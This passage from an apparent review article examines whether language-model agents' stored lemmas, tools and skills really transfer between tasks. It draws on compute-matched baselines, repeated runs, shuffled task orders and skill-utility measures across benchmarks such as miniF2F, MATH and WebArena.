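The prover received several lemmas for this problem. One, about the unrelated function $4^x+6^x+9^x$, scored 0.38. Another showed that $k^{12}=(k^6)^2$ and scored about 0.70, although the final proof used none of its techniques. A third, which stated the same product for any number of factors, scored 0.96, and the prover reproduced it almost exactly. That lemma was very useful here, but hardly any other problem will need it.

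As the 0.70 shows, the measure can find borrowing where there was none, especially with short lemmas. It still found almost no soft reuse. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of solved problems that borrowed from the same lemma as another problem was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the threshold where that share reached exactly zero, 30% to 40% of solved problems still showed soft use of some lemma. Lemmas the prover had seen were also no more likely to resemble two different proofs than lemmas it had never seen.

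The measure would miss a heavily paraphrased lemma. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, therefore used embeddings to compare the meanings of lemmas and proofs. A lemma that helped with two problems should be close to both proofs, but similarity dropped sharply between the closest proof and the second closest.

They also repeated the count of direct reuse with five newer models. The table covers three runs per model. A lemma counts as reused if its name appears in a successful proof, which is the more generous test.

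| Model | Lemmas shown to the prover | Used in at least one proof | Used in more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |

The zeros in the first three rows are weak evidence, because those models worked on only 10% to 20% of the test problems and had few chances to reuse anything. The last two rows cover the whole test half. Llama 3.1 used nearly a third of the lemmas it saw, so it could use lemmas, but it had almost no occasion to use the same one twice.

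### The same budget for both sides

If the lemmas did not carry over, something else must have raised LEGO-Prover's score. The original comparison gave LEGO-Prover and its rivals 100 attempts per problem, but each LEGO-Prover attempt uses much more computation. Its evolver runs in the background the whole time, and its prover calls the model more than once per attempt. The baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, just asks the model to translate the proof and lets Isabelle check it. Using token prices to measure computation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found in 2025 that each LEGO-Prover attempt took about 6 times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

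A fair test therefore needs a compute-matched baseline, an agent that lacks the memory but gets as much computation as the memory system. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reported these shares of problems solved in their 2026 paper.

| Model | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 30.6% | 15.3% |
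| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 29.0% | 15.7% |

LEGO-Prover did better than the baseline with four of the five models when both had the same number of attempts. When both had the same budget, it did better only with Llama 3.1, about the same with GPT-4o, and worse with the other three.

An equal budget left LEGO-Prover with as few as three attempts per problem, which gave its library little time to grow. A second test let the baseline keep going until it had cost roughly as much as the full LEGO-Prover. The baseline generally caught up or stayed ahead. This test was too expensive to run with o3-mini. With Llama 3.1, LEGO-Prover kept a lead, but the extra computation closed more than half of the gap.

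Llama 3.1 was the only case in which the library might still have been helping, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested it further. They again gave each problem a private library, this time on the full test half and over three runs. The amount of computation stayed the same, and the model could still build on lemmas it had developed for the current problem. It solved 30.9% of the problems with private libraries and 29.0% when all problems shared one.

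This result covers kinds of transfer that counting reuse would miss. A lemma that arose from one problem and appeared only in the proof of another would have transferred, but a log would record it as a single use. If lemmas from other problems had helped much, whether the prover copied them, imitated them or took ideas from them, removing them should have lowered the score. Three runs are too few to rule out a benefit of a point or two, but LEGO-Prover's remaining lead with Llama 3.1 probably came from working longer on each problem and correcting its own failed lemmas.

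The critics did not reproduce LEGO-Prover's original score. With GPT-4o mini, their version solved 25.8% of the test problems, about half the rate in the original paper, although their baseline came close to its published score. They tried several rewordings of the prompts and could not explain the difference. The system may suit the older model better. The lack of reuse also appears in the original logs, so it doesn't depend on this result.

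### How TroVE's lead shrank

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) let the baseline generate 15 programs per question, the same number as TroVE.

| System | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Baseline, as first published | 12% |
| Baseline, 1 program per question | 14% |
| Baseline, 15 programs per question | 24% |
| TroVE, as first published | 20% |
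| TroVE, new runs | 22% |
| TroVE, new runs with corrected voting | 25% |

The published baseline score is closest to what a single program achieves, so the original comparison probably set 15 tries against one.

TroVE's paper describes one vote among all 15 programs, but its code first picked a winner from each group of five and then chose among the three winners. This mistake lowered TroVE's score, because an answer with broad support across the groups could lose. With the corrected vote among all 15, TroVE finished a point ahead of the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

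Extra tries help so much because a single program by the baseline was right 14% of the time, but at least one of 15 programs was right for 43% of the questions. Voting recovers some of those answers and reaches 24%. With TroVE, at least one program was right for 44% of the questions, so the toolbox barely widened the range of problems the model could solve. Comparing the two at an equal number of calls slightly favored TroVE, since its runs took 148 hours in total and the baseline's took 84.

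### Tools that agents reuse without benefit

A library can fail to help even when the agent reuses its functions often. On TabMWP, a set of arithmetic questions about small tables, TroVE with Llama 3.1 reused a function that adds up a column 2,326 times in correct programs over three runs, and one that finds a mean 1,381 times. But TroVE answered 57.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for the equal-budget baseline. The functions were so simple that the model could have written them each time.

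Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found a similar result for a third system, AgentOptimizer, which builds Python functions on training problems and then gives them to the model as tools. Some of its functions were more substantial, such as one that computes the volume and surface area of a cone, and the model did call them on new problems. On geometry questions with GPT-4o, AgentOptimizer scored 64.2%, while an agent with only a Python interpreter scored 66.3%. AgentOptimizer cost \$11.22 on average, and the simpler agent cost \$1.28.

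Most of that cost came from building the library, which could be acceptable if many later tasks shared it. Let $B$ be the cost of building a library, $N$ the number of tasks that use it, $c$ the cost of a task with the library and $c_0$ the cost without it. The library saves computation only if

$$\frac{B}{N} + c < c_0.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks toward zero. But reading the library usually made each new problem 17% to 40% more expensive for AgentOptimizer, so $c$ was larger than $c_0$ and using the library would have been more expensive over any number of tasks.

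*SkillDroid* (2026) turns a successful sequence of taps on a phone into a skill that can run again without calling the model at every step. Its success rate was 23 points higher than the baseline's, and 62 points higher on deleting a contact. Extra computation can't explain the overall gain, because the system made 49% fewer calls to the model. But the phone tasks recur in nearly the same form, so the experiment shows that remembering a routine is useful and gives little evidence of transfer.

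### Would other tasks or better models change the result?

In 2024, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledged that, despite their findings, the two systems might be able to learn reusable tools but have had nothing worth reusing. The problems in MATH vary widely, and what they share, such as testing for primes, is already in standard Python libraries. Wang, Xin and colleagues had likewise attributed their low rate of copying to miniF2F, where many problems are too easy to need a lemma.

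This is plausible, and agents do reuse tools more when tasks are more repetitive. In SkillCraft, whose tasks are repetitive, Chen and colleagues found that agents used each skill an average of 2.3 to 3.0 times on easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times on hard ones. The best models cut their token use by more than three quarters on the hard tasks. But the hard tasks are hard partly because they repeat the same calls more often, so much of this reuse probably happens within a single task. To separate the two explanations, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest building an artificial dataset around a known library, so researchers would know in advance which tools should be worth saving.

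The reply still leaves the original claims unsupported. Both papers reported gains on these datasets and credited them to the library, but if the datasets offered nothing to reuse, the gains must have come from something else.

Another reply is that the models were weak. ChatGPT in 2023 and the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama were much less reliable than today's models at writing general functions and recognising when to call them. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) supports this. Over a series of tasks in five domains, GPT-4o built a large library of narrow skills and seldom used them, while the newer GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and used it more often.

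However, a better model also needs a library less. TroVE beat the equal-budget baseline on four of ten sets of questions with CodeLlama, but on only one with the stronger Llama 3.1. Neither model is strong by today's standards, so the trend may not continue, but it shows that using a better model doesn't automatically make the library more useful.

The possibility that an item can help as an example matters more for agents whose memories are written advice. An agent that follows the note "check that the list is complete" may not repeat any of those words in its actions, and measures of direct and soft reuse would then both miss it. For such agents, the private-library experiment is a better model than the log analysis because it tests whether notes from other tasks help, regardless of how they do so.

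### Reuse in current agents

Agents from 2026 often use the skills they have saved. In *SkillAny* (2026), an agent running GPT-4.1 called a retrieved skill in 31% of its steps on a code-hosting site and 56% on a shopping site, and the rates on three other kinds of site fell in between. These averages include failed tasks and early tasks, when the library was still empty. The near-total absence of reuse in LEGO-Prover and in TroVE's work on MATH therefore does not hold for all language models with libraries. Tasks on websites are far more repetitive than competition mathematics, since almost every shopping task involves a search.

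An agent can use saved skills in a high share of its steps even if little of the library is useful, because a single search routine could account for most of that use. *Skill-Pro* (2026) proposes a measure closer to transfer, the fraction of stored items that the agent uses on tasks other than the ones it learned them from. One popular skill can't raise that number by much. But an item counts after a single use, whether or not it helped, so it's still necessary to compare task scores.

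An agent with skill folders may never open a skill that would help. *Skill Roulette* (2026) tests how reliably coding agents open relevant skills and points out that finishing a task does not prove that they opened them. An agent is more likely to miss a skill when a task needs several. If a task needs four skills and the agent opens each with an independent probability of 0.6, it will open all four only 13% of the time.

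The argument for comparing agents at equal computing budgets has held up better than the finding about single use, but it casts doubt on some results much more than others. LEGO-Prover used 6 to 14 times as much computation per attempt as its baseline. ReasoningBank used only about 5% more tokens per task than the same agent without a memory, which is unlikely to explain a large gain. Extra computation is more likely to explain EvoSkill's improvement on web research, because the skill includes instructions to search more.

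## Do the gains hold across repeated runs, task orders and long task streams?

Researchers who build memories for web agents usually report a single run with the tasks in one order. In August 2026, Ye and colleagues at Salesforce repeated the runs and shuffled the tasks. The gains over an agent without memory almost disappeared in the repeated runs, and on one benchmark, agents with memory did clearly worse than the agent without it when the tasks were shuffled. Studies of longer task streams find gains more often, but these gains depend on which tasks came before and may come more from feedback than from stored skills.

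### Three runs instead of one

Ye and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank three times each on three benchmarks: WebArena; VisualWebArena, whose 910 tasks also require the agent to interpret images; and SCUBA, which has 267 tasks in customer relationship management software. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the notes. They told the model the true outcome of each task before it wrote its notes, whereas ReasoningBank normally relies on the model's own guess, so the test favored the memories in this respect.

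| Benchmark | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena amounts to about 12 tasks. If the memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). After three more runs of each agent, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. This is still above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a small real gain is quite possible.

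The average also combines very different results from individual sites. In the first three runs, ReasoningBank gained 7.0 points on shopping tasks and 5.4 on GitLab, a site for hosting code, but lost 4.6 on map tasks and 6.2 on tasks that span several sites.

Ouyang and colleagues originally reported a much larger gain for ReasoningBank, from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 WebArena tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the same number of tasks, the Salesforce agent reached 55.3% without memory. Ye and colleagues suggest that memory adds less to better agents, but a stronger starting point explains little of the difference here. When they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own harness, it started at 49.0%, close to the original baseline, and gained only 2.0 points. The change of harness and luck in the original run may each explain more.

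Synapse, a memory system that shows the agent full past trajectories, did best on SCUBA with 33.2%. Another system, which lets the agent edit its own folder of notes and skills, scored slightly below the no-memory baseline on a set of office tasks with each of two models.

In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) saw a promising gain disappear in their own experiment. Their system stores an agent's reasoning in git, which programmers use to track changes to code. They compared it with a plain text file, a database that retrieves notes by meaning, and no memory. The agent, running the small model Qwen3.5-9B, answered graduate-level science questions using lessons from 30 other questions.

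| Memory | Accuracy on 40 questions | Accuracy on 98 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| Text file | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Database | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| Git | 72.5% | 58.2% |

On 40 questions, git led by 15 points, or six questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.5 to +32.5. The team decided to repeat the test before reporting a benefit, and on 98 questions the lead was 1.0 point, or one question. The text file moved from last place to first and the database from second place to last, so the ranking on 40 questions was mostly noise.

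### How a memory can magnify luck

Agents are inconsistent even without a memory. In three runs, the Salesforce agent solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once but only 43.3% every time. Much of this variation averages out across tasks, because a lucky success on one task has no effect on the next. With a memory, that success can become a note that the agent reads on dozens of later tasks, so early luck, good or bad, can affect the whole run.

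The effect is easy to express mathematically. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. The variance of its average score $\bar X$ over $N$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{N^2}\left[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\right].$$

If the tasks don't affect each other, the covariances between their results are zero. A memory can make them positive, and even tiny correlations add up over so many pairs of tasks. For 180 equally uncertain tasks, an average correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of the score by two thirds. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation between runs by about that much, from 2.0 to 3.3 points, and the gap between the best and worst run from 4.4 to 7.8 points.

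Ye and colleagues made 24 such comparisons across both memories and 12 groups of tasks. The spread rose in 17, fell in five and stayed the same in two. They also observed the mechanism on map tasks, where a questionable workaround became more common in runs that stored it earlier.

The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and both memories share one baseline in each group. On SCUBA's administrator tasks, for instance, the three baseline runs were almost identical by chance, so both memories look far more erratic by comparison. When Ye and colleagues tried ReasoningBank with two other models, the spread rose in 12 of 24 cases, as expected by chance alone. A memory can clearly amplify chance differences between runs in principle, but it is uncertain whether it usually does.

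ReasoningBank's best and worst runs differed by 9.4 points on GitLab tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 13.2 points on Reddit tasks with GPT-OSS-120B. A single run therefore can't establish a gain of a few points on task groups of this size. Repeating runs isn't always expensive, since one pass through all of WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost about \$25.

### Easy tasks first

Researchers usually run benchmark tasks in numbered order. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of an agent without memory along three such sequences. In two of them, it started at about 75% and fell below 40% after the first 150 or so tasks. The default order therefore works as a curriculum, in which an agent with memory stores notes from easy successes before it reaches the hard tasks, whereas real users don't sort their requests by difficulty.

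To see how much the order mattered, the team shuffled the tasks on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and memory | No memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

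On WebArena, shuffling the task order turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5 points. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank stayed slightly above the baseline in both shuffled orders. The often-quoted loss therefore applies only to ReasoningBank on WebArena, although Agent Workflow Memory also did worse on both benchmarks after shuffling.

Each shuffled order had three runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain losses this large. But two random orders are too few to show how much results vary between orders, or whether these two were typical. The team also used one set of no-memory runs as the baseline for every order. This is fair if tasks don't affect each other, but some web tasks, such as posting a comment, change the site. If those changes persist, shuffling could make later tasks easier or harder even for an agent without memory. Running the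 no-memory agent in the shuffled orders would show whether this happens.

The loss from shuffling more likely comes from what the agent writes when it meets hard tasks early than from a lack of related experience. In any order, one of two similar tasks comes first, so on average an agent has already seen just as many similar tasks. Ye and colleagues found faulty notes, such as advice to use tools the agent didn't have. Giving the model more information when it wrote notes recovered 31% of the loss, but they could not explain the rest.

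Agents sometimes do better when they start with hard tasks. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested household tasks and simulated science experiments in two orders, easy to hard and hard to easy. The paper's own system, ReMem, which lets the agent discard unhelpful memories as it works, succeeded on 77% of tasks from easy to hard and 81% from hard to easy. A simpler system that retrieves similar past attempts succeeded on 57% and 69%, respectively. The baseline scored 41%.

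Wei and colleagues conclude that successes on harder tasks transfer better. ReMem's difference is only about eight tasks out of 224, and they don't report the spread between runs, so it could be luck. The simpler system's difference, about 26 tasks, is harder to dismiss as luck. These findings don't contradict the Salesforce result, because neither sorted sequence resembles a random one, but they make it doubtful that easy-to-hard is the best order in general.

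Task order can also change which memory system scores best. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which four memory systems worked through the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin, which stores rules about cause and effect, had the highest average score in one order and the lowest in the other.

### More experience, and the wrong experience

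If stored experience transfers, we might expect an agent to improve as it accumulates more. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LifelongAgentBench* by putting the agent's most recent successful trajectories into the prompt, one of the simplest possible forms of memory. Their benchmark has 500 database tasks, 500 operating-system tasks and 396 questions about a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. The table shows success rates with Llama 3.1 8B.

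| Past successes in the prompt | Database | Operating system | Knowledge graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 43% | 28% |
| 1 | 41% | 46% | 35% |
| 4 | 73% | 50% | 33% |
| 16 | 75% | 50% | Out of memory |
| 64 | 78% | 44% | Out of memory |

With this kind of replay, a few examples helped everywhere, but only the database tasks, which have short trajectories, kept benefiting from more. The paper's table therefore partly supports both its abstract, which says replay has limited effectiveness, and its results section, which says replay consistently improves performance.

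The rise from 19% to 78% probably overstates how much the agent learned about databases. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved 74% of the same tasks with no examples. Zheng and colleagues list output-format errors among the common failures, and a single example can teach a format. One could separate learning the format from transfer by showing the agent the same few examples on every task.

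The database scores may also be unstable. For what appears to be the same set-up, the paper elsewhere reports 51% rather than 41% with one past success, and 61% rather than 75% with 16.

Zheng and colleagues then divided the 16 past successes among 16 prompts and let the model vote on each action, which raised the score from 61% to 75%. They did not test voting without past successes, so the voting may account for most of the gain. When Shekar and colleagues tested both voting and memory on 500 maths problems, a vote among five answers raised accuracy from 66.6% to 70.0%, but none of the memories produced a reliable gain. They also let an agent store its own verified solutions as it worked through the problems. The agent showed no sign of learning, with accuracy of 70.4%, 60.0%, 67.2% and 67.2% in successive quarters.

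Which experience an agent has can matter more than how much it has. To test this, Yang and colleagues first measured which tasks help with which others. They showed a model one task as a worked example and checked whether its score on another task rose or fell. They did this for every pair within a set of 120 coding tasks and within a set of 120 tool-use tasks. Three models voted on whether each example was helpful, neutral or harmful.

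They then built task streams that each repeat a single task, called the probe. The agent attempts the probe, then five helpful tasks, then 100 more tasks, with the probe returning after every 6 to 12 of them. In one kind of stream, 70% of those 100 tasks are helpful to the probe, and in the other, 70% are harmful. The agent never stores anything from the probe, so lasting changes in its probe score reflect transfer from other tasks. Yang and colleagues tested eight memory systems, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 50 streams of each kind, with five runs per stream.

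On coding, six of the eight systems did better on later probes than on the first in the mostly helpful streams, with gains of up to 6.7 points. The same six also improved in the mostly harmful streams, perhaps because notes from the five helpful tasks remained in memory. On tool use, there was almost no positive transfer. Even in the mostly helpful streams, the best gain was 0.7 points, and five systems got worse.

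Early gains on coding often faded. In mostly helpful streams, five of the eight systems scored lower on the probe's twelfth appearance than they had after the first five helpful tasks. In mostly harmful streams, all eight did, by 0.8 to 14.3 points. Part of this decline comes from the design, because the opening tasks are all helpful and at most 70% of the later ones are.

Recent tasks had the strongest influence. In a separate coding test, a block of five helpful tasks raised all eight systems' scores on the next probe, while a block of five harmful tasks lowered the scores of four. When a helpful block followed a harmful one, seven of the eight systems improved.

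No system did best on both coding and tool use. AutoSkill, which turns experience into reusable skills, averaged 73.9% across the mostly helpful coding streams, compared with 70.2% without memory, but scored slightly below the baseline on tool use. Agent Workflow Memory fell 4.6 points below the baseline on coding and matched it on tool use. Wei and colleagues had also found no gain from Agent Workflow Memory across four simulated environments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its poor results at Salesforce don't seem specific to one harness or to websites.

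Checking what an agent retrieves from memory before using it can make the memory safer. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the model keeps, summarises or ignores what it has retrieved. This step reduced the later declines for all three systems they tried but lowered AutoSkill's average coding score.

### What carries the gain over a long stream

*ContinualSkillBench* has more encouraging results. It gives agents 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can add or revise skills. Three models attempted every task both this way and from scratch. Experience raised the score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, and the average across all of them rose from 0.44 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1.

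Agents with experience had their earlier work in the prompt, feedback on that work, and a library of skills. To isolate the library's effect, the researchers ran two of the models in three of the fields without it. On tasks where every version gave a valid answer, agents starting from scratch averaged 0.469, agents with earlier work and feedback averaged 0.585, and agents that also kept a library averaged 0.582. Writing up experience as skills therefore added nothing, on average, to the gain from earlier work and feedback.

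Agents with a library did as well as or better than agents without one on questions that require an exact answer, in all six comparisons. On open-ended questions, agents without a library did better in five of six, perhaps because a stored procedure leads the agent to follow an earlier solution too closely.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how answers are graded. On exact-answer healthcare questions, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 0.32 to 0.86, with or without a library. A jump that large within 100 tasks more likely comes from learning the expected answer format than from new medical knowledge. Learning the format counts as transfer, but it would be of little use outside the benchmark.

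The task order was also favourable. The researchers sorted each series from easy to hard and placed tasks early if they seemed likely to help with later ones. They used one order per field and reported one score per combination, so the results show what experience can do under good conditions, without the checks that changed the conclusions at Salesforce.

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are closer to a working career. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 job scenarios, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the scenarios.

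Agents in the exam keep their notes and skills from one assignment to the next, but the exam's headline gain does not measure transfer. The completion rate rose by a median of 5.3 points when agents could read feedback on a failed submission and retry the same assignment once. This mainly shows that agents can correct their work when told what is wrong. Passing an extra assignment also unlocks another, which can raise the completion rate further.

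### Do stronger models gain more or less?

Four of these studies ran the same test with several models. For LifelongAgentBench, the table uses whichever number of past successes worked best for each model, which makes the memory look more effective. For Evo-Memory, it uses the results for ReMem, and for the Salesforce study, it uses those for ReasoningBank with tasks in the default order.

| Test | Model | Baseline | With experience | Change in points |
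|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, database tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 78 | +59 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 81 | 90 | +9 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B | 82 | 77 | −5 |
| Wei and colleagues, four simulated environments | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 50 | +14 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49 | 78 | +29 |
| *ContinualSkillBench*, five fields | GPT-4o | 21 | 28 | +7 |
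| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 | 64 | +8 |
| Ye and colleagues, WebArena | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 40.5 | −0.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 51.0 | +2.0 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 56.3 | +1.5 |

The gains show no consistent trend with model strength. Wei and colleagues write that smaller models benefit most, which fits the two Gemini models they tested. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet started highest of the three models and gained the most. Ye and colleagues argue that memories add less to stronger agents, but the weakest model in their own harness gained nothing. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

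A weak model has more room to improve, and examples can fix basic mistakes such as a wrong output format. A strong model makes fewer of those mistakes but may be better at picking out the notes that apply. Which model gains more probably depends on the task and on what the memory contains.

Shekar and colleagues varied how closely a stored worked example resembled a new maths problem. Near-copies of the problem raised accuracy by 12 to 13.5 points for a model with 7 billion parameters, and by 22.5 to 28.5 points for a model about 4.5 times larger. Examples that shared only a method with the problem did not help either model.

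## What makes a stored skill useful on a different task?

Agents benefit more from skills that cover one part of a task than from skills that cover all of it, and on average more from written notes than from code. Feng and colleagues at Stony Brook University found this in August 2026 with 11 models. Even the best combination raised success by only about 2 percentage points. Skills written by human experts help far more, mainly when they fit the task closely and the agent doesn't have to search for them.

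### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

Suppose an agent has to order all the weightlifting benches in a shopper's Amazon cart. It could store the whole task as one skill, or store logging in, filtering the cart and placing the order as three separate skills. A separate login skill is more likely to be useful later than the single combined skill, because many tasks require logging in and few involve weightlifting benches.

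Feng and colleagues compared these two approaches using two versions of an agent. One completes the whole task in a single run, then writes one skill covering all of it. The other has a planner that sets one subtask at a time, an executor that carries it out and a summarizer that passes on the result, and it writes a skill after every subtask. Each version ran with text notes, with Python functions and with no memory, for a total of six conditions. Both versions had the same instructions for writing skills, and the harness retrieved up to five skills whose descriptions matched the current task or subtask.

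The tasks came from three benchmarks: 417 tasks in simulated apps (AppWorld), 300 office tasks (OfficeBench) and 92 data-science tasks (KramaBench). Without memory, the whole-task agent succeeded 22.1% of the time and the subtask agent 24.8%, because breaking a task down helps on its own. The table therefore compares each agent with its own baseline. It shows the change in average success across the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

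| Model | Whole-task text | Whole-task code | Subtask text | Subtask code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | −1.2 | −4.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.5 | −20.9 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −5.2 | −6.5 | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.2 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

Subtask notes raised success in 20 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in 12, while whole-task notes raised it in 10 and lowered it in 21. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, but Gemma-3-27B is an exception, since subtask notes lowered its success on all three benchmarks.

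GPT-OSS-120B, which often called a stored function once and then stopped, accounts for almost half of the large average loss from whole-task code. Without it, the average would be about −2.5 points. Text generally worked better than code, but Gemini-3.1-Pro, by far the strongest model in the study, did best with subtask code on AppWorld, where its success rate rose from 68.3% to 77.5%.

Task order changed the results for ReasoningBank, so it could have mattered here too. Feng and colleagues reran four of the larger models with the tasks shuffled and got nearly the same effects. Subtask notes raised success by 3.8 points in the original order and 3.6 in the new one, while whole-task notes lowered it by 1.3 and 1.6. The effects are therefore unlikely to be due to the original task order, though the study tested only two orders.

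Another experiment tested whether the skills themselves made the difference by giving the subtask agent's skills to the whole-task agent. In tests with two models, the whole-task agent scored 9.9 points higher on average with these skills than with its own. It scored 12.4 points above its no-memory baseline on AppWorld but only about matched the baseline on the other two benchmarks, so much of the 9.9-point gain came from avoiding the harm its own skills had caused.

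The design may have put whole-task skills at a disadvantage. It allowed only one skill per run, whereas Agent Workflow Memory can extract several short workflows from a single run, so these results don't apply directly to that system. Both agents also stored skills whether or not they had solved the task. About three quarters of all the skills, and 83% of those stored as whole-task code, came from failed tasks. Keeping only skills from solved tasks might work better.

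The agent received a stream of tasks from one benchmark at a time. A skill could help with a different task in the same apps, but the agent never carried skills from AppWorld to OfficeBench. For example, remembering how to log in to a simulated shop is useful for later tasks in that shop, but the study doesn't show that such a skill would help with unfamiliar software.

### Specific, but not too specific

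Feng and colleagues explain their results with two properties of a skill. A useful skill should be specific, meaning close to at least one real task, and abstract, meaning relevant to many tasks. They measure both with embeddings. Let $c_j$ be the cosine similarity between the skill and the $j$th of $N$ task instructions. Then

$$\text{specificity}(s) = P\left(\cos(t_i, t_k) \leq \max_j c_j\right),$$

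which is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two randomly chosen tasks, $t_i$ and $t_k$, are to each other. The other measure is

$$\text{abstractness}(s) = \frac{\exp H\left(\text{softmax}(c/\tau)\right)}{N}, \qquad \tau = 0.1.$$

The softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and $H$ is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are equal. The numerator is roughly the number of tasks the skill is relevant to, so the whole expression is a fraction of all tasks. The utility score is the product:

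$$\text{utility}(s) = \text{specificity}(s) \cdot \text{abstractness}(s).$$

Take an invented benchmark of four tasks. They form six pairs, with similarities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order all weightlifting benches | 0.70, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Log in and open the cart | 0.45, 0.45, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
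| Check your work | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The login skill's highest similarity is 0.45, which is at least as high as the similarity of four of the six pairs, so its specificity is 4/6. The softmax gives shares of 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. Their entropy is about 1.28, which is equivalent to an even spread over $e^{1.28}$, or about 3.6, of the four tasks, giving a score of 0.90. The errand is too narrow and the general advice too vague, so both score lower than the login skill.

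Subtask skills generally scored higher than whole-task skills, and text skills generally scored higher than code skills. Agents also succeeded more often when they retrieved higher-scoring skills. For the subtask agent, success rose from 22.8% on the tasks with the lowest-scoring retrieved skills to 31.0% on those with the highest. Part of this correlation may come from mixing benchmarks. Agents retrieved higher-scoring skills on KramaBench than on AppWorld and succeeded more than twice as often, which could happen even if the score were unrelated to success.

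In a further test that avoids that problem, Feng and colleagues split each library at its median score and gave the whole-task agent only one half at a time, on the same tasks and with the same number of skills per task. The table averages the results for two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, over text and code. The last column gives the same models' average without memory.

| Benchmark | Whole-task skills, low half | Whole-task skills, high half | Subtask skills, low half | Subtask skills, high half | No memory |
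|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 10.2% | 15.4% | 29.6% | 30.5% | 17.4% |
| OfficeBench | 26.0% | 30.3% | 31.5% | 34.0% | 37.7% |
| KramaBench | 36.9% | 38.3% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 42.3% |

The high-scoring half did better in all six comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.2 points. The smaller differences could easily be chance, but the consistent direction suggests that the score measures something real. However, a developer can't use the score to decide whether to use a memory at all. Even the high-scoring half of the whole-task skills left the agent below its no-memory baseline on every benchmark, and both halves of the subtask skills did the same on OfficeBench.

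The score also depends on the wording of every task in the benchmark, including tasks the agent hasn't attempted yet. An agent in real use could compare its skills only with past tasks, so the score would be less reliable if its new tasks were different.

### Skills written by experts

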